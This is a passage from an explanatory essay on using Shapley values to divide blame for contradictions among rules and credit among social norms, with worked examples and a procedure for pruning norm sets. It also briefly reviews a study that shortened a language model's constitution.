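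In *On the Measure of Conflicts*, Hunter and Konieczny (2010) use the Shapley value to divide the inconsistency of a contradictory set of logical formulas among its formulas. The formulas are the players, a coalition's worth is the amount of inconsistency it contains, and each formula's share is its blame for the set's inconsistency.

### Minimal inconsistent subsets

Suppose a company has four rules for staff who find a security flaw. Let a mean that they report the flaw, b that they delete the record of it, and c that they change their password.

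| | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report the flaw | a |
| 2 | Do not report the flaw | not a |
| 3 | Do not report the flaw, and delete the record | not a, and b |
| 4 | Change your password | c |

A set of formulas is inconsistent if they cannot all be true. An inconsistent set is a minimal inconsistent subset if removing any one member makes the rest consistent. Rules 1 and 2 form one such subset, and rules 1 and 3 form another. Rules 1, 2 and 3 are inconsistent but not minimal, because rule 1 still contradicts rule 3 if the company drops rule 2. Rule 4 belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset.

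The company has to drop at least one rule from every minimal inconsistent subset to restore consistency. Each subset can therefore count as one conflict, and the number of subsets, here 2, measures the inconsistency of the whole rule set.

### An equal share of each conflict

With this measure, the Shapley value has a simple closed form. A coalition's worth is the number of minimal inconsistent subsets it contains, so each of these subsets has a Harsanyi dividend of 1 and every other coalition has a dividend of 0.

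The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition. If |M| is the number of rules in M, then

blame(i) = the sum, over all minimal inconsistent subsets M that contain i, of 1 / |M|

Logic alone supplies these dividends, whereas in the tax society a designer would have to simulate all the coalitions to find them.

Rule 1, "Report the flaw", belongs to two conflicts of two rules each, so its blame is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Rules 2 and 3 each belong to one conflict and get 1/2. The password rule belongs to none and gets 0. Averaging over the orders in which the rules can be added gives the same result. For example, rule 1 creates no conflict if it is added before rules 2 and 3, one if it is added between them, and two if it is added after both, which averages to 1.

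The blame for each conflict is split equally among the rules in it, so rules in larger conflicts get smaller shares. Suppose a shop has four rules: keep the front door open, keep the back door open, never have both open, and keep the front door shut. The first three rules form one conflict, and the first and last form another. The first rule's blame is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, the last rule's is 1/2, and the other two get 1/3 each.

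Hunter and Konieczny considered a simpler score, the fall in inconsistency when one formula is removed, but rejected it because of cases like the following. An office rule requires somebody to work on a public holiday, and ten other rules each give one of the ten employees the day off. Removing any one of the eleven rules resolves the conflict, so each rule scores 1, and this would be true in an office of any size. The Shapley value gives each rule 1/11, and this share shrinks as the office grows.

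Straßer, Raddaoui and Jabbour, in *Decomposing Inconsistencies* (2025), compare these scores with the Banzhaf value, which gives each rule in the office only 1/1,024.

### Other measures of inconsistency

Each rule's blame depends on which measure the designer chooses to divide. Hunter and Konieczny also use a drastic measure, which is 1 for any inconsistent set and 0 for any consistent one. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) describes another, which counts the problematic members, meaning those that belong to at least one conflict. The three measures divide the blame among the company's rules as follows.

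| | Number of conflicts | Drastic measure | Number of problematic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| 2. Do not report | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 3. Do not report, and delete | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 4. Change your password | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

All three rank the rules in the same order, but only the first follows the closed form. Straßer and colleagues extend the closed form to any measure that counts subsets, if adding a formula never removes a subset from the count and every newly counted subset contains the added formula. They list the number of problematic formulas as a qualifying measure, but it fails the second condition, because adding "report" to "do not report" makes the older rule problematic as well as the new one. The closed form would give rules 1, 2 and 3 a blame of 1 each, whereas the correct Shapley values are those in the table.

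Counting conflicts also gives a contradiction between two rules the same weight as one that takes eleven rules to produce. A designer who disagrees can count each conflict as 1/|M| instead of 1, where |M| is the number of rules in the conflict. Each of those rules then gets a share of 1/|M|², which is 1/4 for a conflict between two rules and 1/121 for the office's eleven-rule conflict. *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures* (Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure, among others, to norms.

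### From blame to revision

The rule with the most blame, "report the flaw", is the only one whose removal makes the other three consistent. If the company drops either of the rules against reporting instead, a conflict remains.

Hunter and Konieczny sketch three uses for such scores, without testing them:

- Someone who has to reason from an inconsistent set can rank its formulas from least to most blame and apply an existing method that gives priority to those at the top. A simple method would accept rule 4, then rules 2 and 3, and reject rule 1 because it contradicts what is already there.
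- Someone who receives new information can accept it only if it adds a lot of information and little contradiction.
- Parties who negotiate can repeatedly select the formulas with the most blame and weaken them until no conflict remains. The company might weaken rule 1 to "report the flaw or tell your manager". Staff could then obey all four rules by telling their manager.

Weakening a rule is often better than deleting it, because the weakened rule may still serve part of its purpose. The blame shows which rule to weaken, but not how. Changing the rule to "Report the flaw or change your password" would also remove the conflict, but the new rule would add nothing because rule 4 already requires the password change.

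*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) proposes a similar use for statements with probabilities attached. An engineer calculates how much each statement contributes to the inconsistency and uses the results to choose which one to modify.

However, some members of a set can't be revised. *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (2019) raises this problem for companies whose rule bases contain indisputable facts. Suppose an employee has found a flaw, one rule requires anyone who finds a flaw to report it, and another forbids reporting it. The fact and the two rules form a minimal inconsistent subset, so each gets 1/3, although the company can't change the fact. If the designer holds the fact fixed and treats only the rules as players, each rule gets 1/2.

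Arieli and colleagues make this separation for norms by keeping facts and constraints in separate lists. Their norms have the form "given x, it ought to be that y". A minimally inconsistent norm set contains only norms. It is a smallest group whose obligations contradict each other or the constraints. They suggest that counting how many of these sets a norm belongs to could help people revise a rulebook, but leave this to future work.

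### When the most blamed rule is worth keeping

Blame measures only a rule's part in contradictions. "Report the flaw" is presumably the most valuable of the company's four rules, yet it has the most blame, only because two rules contradict it.

Suppose that simulations give an alignment with security of 0.6 when rules 1 and 4 are in force, and −0.4 when rules 2, 3 and 4 are. These are the only two consistent sets to which no rule can be added without causing a contradiction. If the company drops the most blamed rule, it is left with the worse set. It would do better to use logic to list such sets and simulation to choose between them. But the list can be long, since ten separate pairs of contradictory rules produce 1,024 such sets.

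Pruning by credit for alignment would take the rules' effects into account, but computing the Shapley value requires a score for every coalition, including the one that contains both "report" and "do not report". The designer could score that coalition by deciding, for example, that the newer rule prevails. The credits would then depend on this decision as well as on the rules.

Repeating a rule also raises the blame of the rule it contradicts. If the company issued five differently worded rules against reporting, "report the flaw" would have a blame of 5/2 and each of the five only 1/2. Someone who wanted to get rid of a rule could therefore increase its blame by restating its opposite. Conversely, deleting rule 2 wouldn't change what staff have to do, because rule 3 already forbids reporting, but it would lower the blame of rule 1 from 1 to 1/2, the same as rule 3's.

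Arieli and colleagues' method for advising agents has a similar bias towards the majority. One version recommends an action if forbidding it would cause more conflict than requiring it. Requiring staff to report the flaw would contradict two of the company's rules, and forbidding it would contradict one, so this version recommends not reporting it. Arieli and colleagues aim to minimise the number of norms an agent violates, which is reasonable if the norms are about equally important.

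Arieli and colleagues' example of a broken promise shows another way blame can mislead. The norms are to keep your promise, not to apologise if you keep it, and to apologise if you don't. An agent has broken its promise, which they enter as both a fact and a constraint. "Keep your promise" then contradicts the constraint by itself, so Hunter and Konieczny's formula gives it a blame of 1 and the other two norms 0. Setting the norm aside makes sense when working out what the agent should do now, which is to apologise, but it would be absurd to repeal the norm because somebody had violated it.

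Sometimes the scores don't distinguish between the rules in conflict. If the company adds a fifth rule, "report the flaw, and delete the record", each of the two rules in favour of reporting contradicts each of the two against it. There are four conflicts, and each of the four conflicting rules has a blame of 1. Hunter and Konieczny give an example with the same structure in which the drastic measure also produces a tie, at 1/4 each.

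Even a designer who only wants to drop as few rules as possible can drop more than necessary by starting with the rule with the most blame. Suppose rule X contradicts three other rules, and each of those three also contradicts a different outer rule. X has a blame of 3/2, the three middle rules have 1 each, and the three outer rules have 1/2 each. Dropping X leaves three separate conflicts, so the designer has to drop four rules in all, although dropping just the three middle rules would have resolved every conflict.

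### When blame is quick to compute

With the closed form, the designer searches for minimal inconsistent subsets instead of scoring every coalition. If the designer knows that rules conflict only in pairs, a set of twenty rules requires 190 comparisons instead of scores for about a million coalitions.

Without such knowledge, the search can be hard. Hunter and Konieczny note that even checking whether a given set is minimally inconsistent is difficult in the worst case, though existing software often finds such sets in practice. A rule set may also have very many minimal inconsistent subsets. If twenty rules each reserve 10% of a budget for a different project, any eleven of them exceed the budget, which makes 167,960 such subsets. These rules are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them a blame of 8,398 without a search, but this shortcut would not work for a less regular set.

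Databases provide many easy cases. *The Shapley Value of Inconsistency Measures for Functional Dependencies* (Livshits and Kimelfeld, 2020) treats the records in a database as the players. A functional dependency requires records that agree on certain fields to agree on another field too. It takes only two records to violate one, so every minimal inconsistent subset is a pair, and a record's blame is half the number of records it conflicts with.

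In their example, nine records describe train 16 at 10:30, but they disagree about where it departs from.

| Departure station | Records | Conflicts per record | Blame per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Philadelphia | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Boston | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Washington | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The blame adds up to 29, the number of conflicting pairs. The Washington record has the most blame because no other record agrees with it, but it could still be correct. The introduction ranks a Philadelphia record above a New York one, but the paper's definition gives the reverse order.

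Some measures make the calculation much harder. Finding a record's blame under the drastic measure involves working out what proportion of the subsets of each size is consistent. Livshits and Kimelfeld prove that this blame takes polynomial time to compute if the dependencies can be written so that the lists of fields they start from form a chain, each containing the one before. For example, one dependency might start from the train number and time, and the next from the train number, time and duration. For all other sets of dependencies, the problem is at least as hard as the counting problems in #P. A simple hard case is a timetable in which each train has one driver and each driver has one train.

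Even in the hard cases, random sampling can estimate the blame under the drastic measure in polynomial time with a small relative error. These results assume that the list of dependencies stays fixed while the number of records grows.

Straßer and colleagues leave open the computational complexity of their more general framework. Other recent work looks for quickly computable measures of how responsible each fact is for a database's answer to a query, rather than for a contradiction. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) does this for ordinary databases, and *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) does it for databases combined with an ontology, a set of general statements from which a program can infer further facts.

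## Dropping the norms with the least credit

A designer who knows each norm's credit may want to drop the norms with the least. Montes and Sierra intend the credits to guide redesign. They propose a cycle in which the designer searches for the best-aligned norm set, examines the Shapley values and the set's alignment with other values, changes the norms or the scoring functions, and searches again until the results are satisfactory. Sierra still presented this cycle in the 2025 keynote, where the designer's last step is to return to defining the norms.

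Neither the papers nor the keynote uses the credits to drop or rewrite norms. Montes and Sierra use them to explain how the norms work in the tax society. No published study seems to have dropped norms by Shapley value and measured the result. The case for doing so depends on mathematics and on evidence from machine learning, where researchers select features and training data by Shapley value.

Pruning would add norm selection to Montes and Sierra's method, which keeps every norm and looks for the best parameters. In 2021 they contrasted this with the work of Serramia and colleagues, who look for the best subset of a list of fixed norms. A designer who prunes and then searches for parameters again chooses both the norms and their parameters.

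### A guarantee for monotone sets

A norm's removal loss has a weight of 1/n in its credit, and in a monotone set no other contribution is negative. The limit for the four norms of the tax society therefore extends to any monotone set of n norms:

removal loss of i ≤ n × φ(i)

The fine in the equality-optimal set has a credit of 0.01, so dropping it lowers the set's alignment of 0.95 by at most about 0.04. The credit is rounded, though, and if its true value is just under 0.015, the limit rises to almost 0.06.

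The guarantee gets weaker as the set grows. With twenty norms, dropping one with a credit of 0.01 can lower alignment by as much as 0.20. For example, if the twenty norms raise alignment by 0.20 only when all of them are in force, each has a credit of 0.01, and dropping any one loses the full 0.20.

The limit on the loss also gets much weaker if the designer drops several norms at once. A group of k norms comes after all the others in 1 / C(n, k) of the orders, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k norms from n. In those orders, the group adds what the set would lose without it, so the loss is at most C(n, k) times the group's total credit. For the fine and redistribution together, the limit is 6 × 0.04 = 0.24. For ten norms out of twenty, the multiplier is 184,756, which makes the limit useless.

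Knowing how the norms work can narrow the range of possible losses from dropping one. Detection has a credit of 0.07 for equality, which by itself is consistent with a loss of up to 0.28. But if the fine is a surcharge on the tax owed, as the credits suggest, nobody pays it without detection, so dropping detection leaves only taxes and redistribution in effect.

The published credits restrict how well that society can do:

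- Taxes without detection raise equality by 0.43 on average, taking the cases with and without the redistribution norm together. This is the difference between the tax and detection credits.
- Adding the redistribution norm to taxes without detection has a total weight of 1/6 in that norm's credit of 0.03, so it raises equality by at most 0.18.
- Taxes and redistribution together therefore raise equality by between 0.43 and 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the full set.

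Removing detection thus lowers alignment by between 0.09 and 0.18, and by at least 0.06 even with the least favourable rounding. This loss is at least about a tenth of the gain, too much for a norm that Montes and Sierra call close to null.

No such limit exists for a set that isn't monotone. For example, the tax norm gets zero credit for the combined value, but dropping it loses the entire gain.

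### Duplicates and partners

Even in a monotone set, the norm with the least credit can be the worst one to drop. Suppose a national law and a local law both require seat belts. Either law alone raises a safety score by 0.6, and so do both together. A ban on using phones while driving adds 0.25, whichever other laws are in force.

| | Credit | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| a. National seat-belt law | 0.30 | 0 |
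| b. Local seat-belt law | 0.30 | 0 |
| c. Phone ban | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each seat-belt law raises the score by 0.6 if it is added before the other and by nothing if it is added after, so its credit is the average, 0.3. The phone ban has the least credit, but dropping it lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.60, while dropping only one seat-belt law leaves the score unchanged. The guarantee holds here but doesn't help, since it only limits the loss to 0.75 for the phone ban and 0.90 for each seat-belt law.

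Removal losses show which norm to drop first, but a designer who used the same figures to choose a second could drop both seat-belt laws and lose 0.6 in alignment. Recalculating after the first removal prevents this mistake, because the remaining seat-belt law then has a credit and a removal loss of 0.6. With three duplicate seat-belt laws, each would have a credit of only 0.2, so dropping every norm with less credit than the phone ban would remove all three.

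Removal losses have the opposite weakness when norms work only together. Suppose a town wants cleaner streets. A bottle deposit and a network of return points add 0.3 to alignment together, but nothing separately. A litter fine and a street-cleaning rule add 0.2 each. The town can keep only two of the four.

| | Credit | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle deposit | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Return points | 0.15 | 0.30 |
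| Litter fine | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Street cleaning | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the town repeatedly drops the norm with the smallest removal loss, it loses the fine and the cleaning rule and keeps two norms that are worth 0.3 together. If it drops the two norms with the least credit, it keeps the fine and the cleaning rule, which are worth 0.4 together. Here the Shapley values lead to the better choice because they divide the 0.3 between the two norms that produce it, while the removal loss of each one counts the full 0.3.

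The interaction between two norms distinguishes these cases. The designer should drop one of the two seat-belt laws but not both, because their joint dividend is −0.6. The deposit and the return points have a joint dividend of 0.3, so the designer should keep or drop them together.

Removal losses also need far fewer simulations. For twenty norms, they require the scores of 21 coalitions: the full set and the twenty sets that lack one norm. Dropping norms one at a time until only one is left, and recalculating after each removal, requires the scores of 210 coalitions, or 105,000 runs at 500 runs each. Exact credits require the scores of all 1,048,576 coalitions, and a designer who has those can look up the best set of any size. The tax society has only sixteen coalitions, so a designer doesn't need to infer the best smaller set from the credits.

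A removal loss also depends on fewer assumptions about the baseline, because the designer has to decide what absence means only for the dropped norm.

### Selecting features

Machine-learning researchers have more experience of choosing by Shapley value, which they use to select a model's input features. A coalition's worth is then usually how well its features predict an outcome. Daniel Fryer and colleagues questioned this practice in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021). They used small invented games to show that the properties that define the Shapley value can work against feature selection. For example, symmetry requires equal credit for two interchangeable features, although someone selecting features wants to keep only one.

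Even the norm with the most credit can be redundant if it is a broad rule that partly substitutes for several specific ones. Suppose speed bumps raise a town's safety score by 0.3 for each half of the town that has them. A town-wide speed limit raises the score by 0.25 for each half without bumps and adds nothing for a half with them.

| | Credit | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Town-wide speed limit | 0.25 | 0 |
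| Bumps in the north | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| Bumps in the south | 0.175 | 0.05 |

The speed limit has the most credit because it raises alignment a lot when it is added early. Yet it is the only norm that the town can drop without lowering alignment. Dropping either of the two norms with the least credit lowers alignment from 0.60 to 0.55.

Verdinelli and Wasserman compared Shapley values with LOCO in *Feature Importance* (2023). LOCO measures how much worse the predictions become without one feature, so it corresponds to a removal loss. They found that correlation between features distorts both measures. They also asked why a feature's importance in one model should depend on every possible smaller model, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

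Their first question applies to pruning too. What a norm would achieve in an almost empty rulebook matters little in practice if nobody is considering abolishing most of the rules. Interpreting the number is less of a problem for norms, because a norm's credit is its share of the gain in alignment.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the warning that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant variables, which makes them unreliable for feature selection. Similarly, they can give credit to a norm that the full set doesn't need, such as the speed limit that the bumps have made redundant.

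### Selecting training data

Shapley values are also used to choose training data. The players are examples or sources of data, and a coalition's worth is typically the accuracy of a model trained on it. Earlier studies disagreed about whether keeping the data with the highest Shapley values works better than choosing at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this disagreement in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

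They first prove that if any table of scores is possible, no rule that uses only the Shapley values to judge which of two coalitions is worth more can guarantee better results than guessing. A table for n players has 2^n − 1 scores besides that of the empty coalition, but there are only n Shapley values. Many different tables therefore produce the same Shapley values, and for any two coalitions, some of these tables give the higher score to the first and others to the second.

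Their example has two versions, and in both, each of three data owners has a Shapley value of 1/3. In one version, each owner has a different kind of data, so removing any one of them lowers the total value by 1/3. In the other, the first two owners have identical data covering two of the three kinds, and the third owner has the remaining kind. Removing just one of the first two then leaves the total value unchanged, but removing the third still lowers it by 1/3.

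Wang and colleagues assume that the person knows only the Shapley values. That is realistic for some machine-learning methods, where one can compute exact Shapley values without training a model on every subset. But a designer of norms has to simulate coalitions to estimate the credits, so should keep the coalitions' scores and use them.

Wang and colleagues also show when selection by Shapley value works. Suppose each player i has a fixed weight w(i), and the worth of a coalition S is

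v(S) = f(w(0) + the sum of w(i) over the members of S)

where w(0) is a constant and f is a function that never falls as its input rises. Keeping the k players with the highest Shapley values is then optimal for every k. Norms might fit this pattern if they all reduce traffic by fixed amounts and the value depends only on total traffic. The benefit of each further reduction could shrink or grow without affecting the ranking.

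Under the formula, if replacing norm i with norm j raises the score of one coalition, the same replacement can never lower the score of another. The seat-belt example violates this condition. Replacing the local seat-belt law with the phone ban raises the score from 0.60 to 0.85 when the national law is in force, but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.25 when no other norm is. The formula also rules out norms that help some coalitions and harm others, because adding a norm with a given weight always moves the total in the same direction, yet the tax norm does both for the combined value.

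Wang and colleagues randomly mislabeled some of the training examples. They estimated Shapley values from 40,000 evaluations and compared the highest-valued data to 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, selection by Shapley value did only slightly better than the average random subset, and sometimes worse. It did much worse than the best random subset. When many labels were wrong, it came close to the best random subset or beat it.

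The difference makes sense because a wrongly labelled example is usually worse than a correct one, whatever other data the model is trained on. Wang and colleagues prove that selecting examples by Shapley value is optimal if this is always true and the number kept equals the number of good examples. By analogy, the credits should be better for finding a few harmful rules in a rulebook than for choosing among rules that all do some good.

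Wang and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the Shapley values are likely to be useful. They fit the formula above to the scores already collected to estimate the Shapley values, so the check needs no further evaluations. They tried this on 200 versions of each dataset, with 0 to 50% of the labels wrong. Selection by Shapley value came closer to the best subset found as the formula's fit improved. When the fit was poor, the results varied too much to predict. A designer of norms could run the same check on simulated coalitions, though Wang and colleagues warn that the quality of the fit may not be comparable between kinds of data.

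They measured the selected data's performance on the same validation set they had used to calculate the Shapley values. This suited their theoretical question but may make the method look better than it would on new data. Pruning norms carries a similar risk. A designer who picks the smallest of twenty noisy removal losses tends to pick a norm that looked harmless partly by chance. With 500 runs per coalition, a removal loss can have a standard error of up to 0.06, so the designer should check the chosen removal with fresh runs.

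### Shorter constitutions for language models

Developers of language models also write lists of rules and want to know which ones matter. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model on AI judgements of which responses best follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut one of Anthropic's constitutions from 58 principles to 15.

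They had a language model choose between pairs of responses according to each principle, and recorded which principles tended to lead to the same choices. They then kept principles that were not redundant, that consistently belonged to the same group, and that were well connected to others. This procedure does not use Shapley values or removal losses, and unlike selection by credit, it checks for duplicates from the start.

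Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, using 11,230 conversations, and compared both with the model they had started from.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round safeguards) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resistance to misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
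| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The model trained on 15 principles did better on two of the three safety tests and about as well on everything else. So a designer can apparently discard three quarters of a constitution without much harm. But there was no comparison with a model trained on 15 randomly chosen principles, so the result may not be due to the selection method. Only one model was trained per constitution, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

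Kyrychenko and colleagues measured each principle separately before and after training. Before training, they checked how often a model guided by a principle chose the response that people preferred. Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights did best, and those about neutrality and caution did worst. After training, they had a judge model apply each principle to responses from the trained models and the starting model. The trained models did best on principles about neutrality and caution, and worst on those about ethics and rights. A principle's individual score before training was therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model would follow it.

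For two of the discarded principles, there is no sign that dropping them made the model worse at following them. On a principle about making minimal assumptions, which was not among the 15, the judge preferred the trained model's responses 64% of the time with the short constitution and 60% with the long one. For a principle about caution with medical advice, the figures were 63% and 62%. Each figure comes from 300 queries, with a standard error of about three percentage points, so the increases may be noise.

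None of these measurements is a removal loss, which would require training a model without the principle. Doing this for each of the 58 principles would take 59 models, including one trained on the full list. Exact Shapley values for the 15 remaining principles would take 32,768 models. Kyrychenko and colleagues developed their method because training a model for each variation of a constitution takes so much time and computing power.

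### More than one value

A norm that contributes little to one value may be essential to another. Montes and Sierra scored each of their optimised norm sets on the values it was not optimised for. The last row shows the set they found by maximising the lower of its alignments with equality and fairness.

| Norm set | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
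| Optimised for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Optimised for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Optimised for the combined value | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Optimised for the lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The equality-optimal norms score −0.28 on fairness, meaning that only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest segment. The norms optimised for the combined value score 0.24 lower on equality but 1.16 higher on fairness, a trade-off that a designer who looked only at equality would miss.

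Montes and Sierra concluded in 2021 that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is reasonably compatible with equality. They explain this compatibility by noting that the fairness-optimal norms also make many honest agents poorer, which narrows the distribution of wealth. Sierra repeated in 2025 that fairness indirectly leads to equality but not the reverse.

Each set improves both values compared with the baseline row, which has no norms. The equality-optimal norms raise fairness by 0.31, from −0.59 to −0.28, and the fairness-optimal norms raise equality by 0.26. The equality-optimal norms are bad for fairness only compared with the other optimised sets or with a neutral score of zero.

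The fine adds so little to equality that a designer who cared only about equality could reasonably drop it from the equality-optimal set. But then a caught evader would pay the same tax as everyone else, and an evader who escaped would pay nothing. Evaders could only gain from trying, so fairness would presumably fall even further below zero. Montes and Sierra did not publish the fairness credits of the equality-optimal norms, but in the fairness-optimal set the fine has a fairness credit of 0.42.

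The designer could find the missing credits without running more simulations. The final state of each run records everyone's wealth and who the evaders are, so the designer can score the same states for fairness as well as equality. The same applies to removal losses and to any other value that depends on the recorded states.

The values need to be checked separately even when they are combined into one score. The equality-optimal norms improve both equality and fairness, but their combined score is slightly below the baseline's. The score multiplies the two values, and fairness is still negative, so higher equality makes the product more negative. A designer who saw only the combined score might reject these norms.

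### Dropping a norm or changing its settings

A norm can have a low credit because its settings are close to the baseline, rather than because it is unimportant. Redistribution's credit for equality is only 0.03, partly because the set's shares differ little from the baseline's equal shares. The credit measures what the present settings achieve, and other settings might achieve more.

Changing the amount of a fine that has little credit would be less drastic than abolishing it. A designer who suspects that a norm is badly set can change one parameter slightly and simulate again. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz propose a mechanism that automatically revises sanctions while the system is running, because designers can't foresee every situation in which the norms will have to work.

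Changing the other norms can also reduce the loss from dropping a norm. The removal loss is calculated with the other norms' settings unchanged, but the designer can search for better settings after the removal. In Lambert's example, abolishing the tax lowers equality from 1 to 0.894 if the transfers stay as they are. If the government instead divides the same total of 42 in transfers so that the three poorest people each end up with 34, equality is 0.937, a loss of 0.063 instead of 0.106.

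Re-optimising the remaining norms can therefore change which norm's removal loses the least alignment. Dropping a norm with a small removal loss may be worse than dropping one with a larger loss, if changes to the other norms can make up for almost all of the larger loss but none of the smaller one. To find out which norm to drop, the designer has to run a new search for each candidate.

The comparison also depends on how good the search is. Montes and Sierra's search ended at 0.95 for equality, although Riad and colleagues later found settings above 0.999 in a similar tax society. The room for improvement was therefore about 0.05, which is also about the most that dropping the fine could lower the score. If a new search without the fine reached 0.97, that would not prove the society was better off without it, because a longer search with the fine might have scored even higher. For a fair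 comparison, both searches need the same amount of effort.

The guarantee for monotone sets still holds after the designer removes a norm if the remaining norms keep their settings, because every coalition of the smaller set was already a coalition of the larger one. It may not hold if the designer re-optimises the remaining norms, so the designer has to repeat the test on the new set. Montes and Sierra considered using monotonicity to simplify the search, by starting from the baseline and optimising one parameter at a time. They rejected the idea because they could not guarantee in advance that the best norm set would be monotone. Two of their three optimised sets were not monotone.

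### A procedure for pruning

A designer who wants a smaller norm set could proceed as follows, after resolving any contradictions between the rules:

1. Score the full set and every set that lacks one norm. The differences are the removal losses. If credits are available and the set is monotone, n times a norm's credit gives an upper limit on its loss and can identify harmless removals without further simulations.
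2. Test the interactions among the norms that look cheap to drop, by removing them in pairs. If removing two norms costs more than the sum of their separate losses, they probably duplicate each other, and at least one should stay. If it costs less, they probably depend on each other. Norms that depend on each other may be worth dropping together even if their separate losses are large, so the designer should also test pairs that are known to work as a team.
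3. Score the same final states for every value that matters, and reject any removal that does unacceptable harm to one of them. For the equality-optimal tax system, this is the step at which the fine would probably be saved.
4. Drop one norm, or one group that works only together, and re-optimise the others. Give the full set an equally thorough search, and compare the two results using fresh runs.
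5. Recalculate the removal losses and interactions before dropping anything else. Stop when the next removal would cost more alignment than the simpler rulebook is worth.
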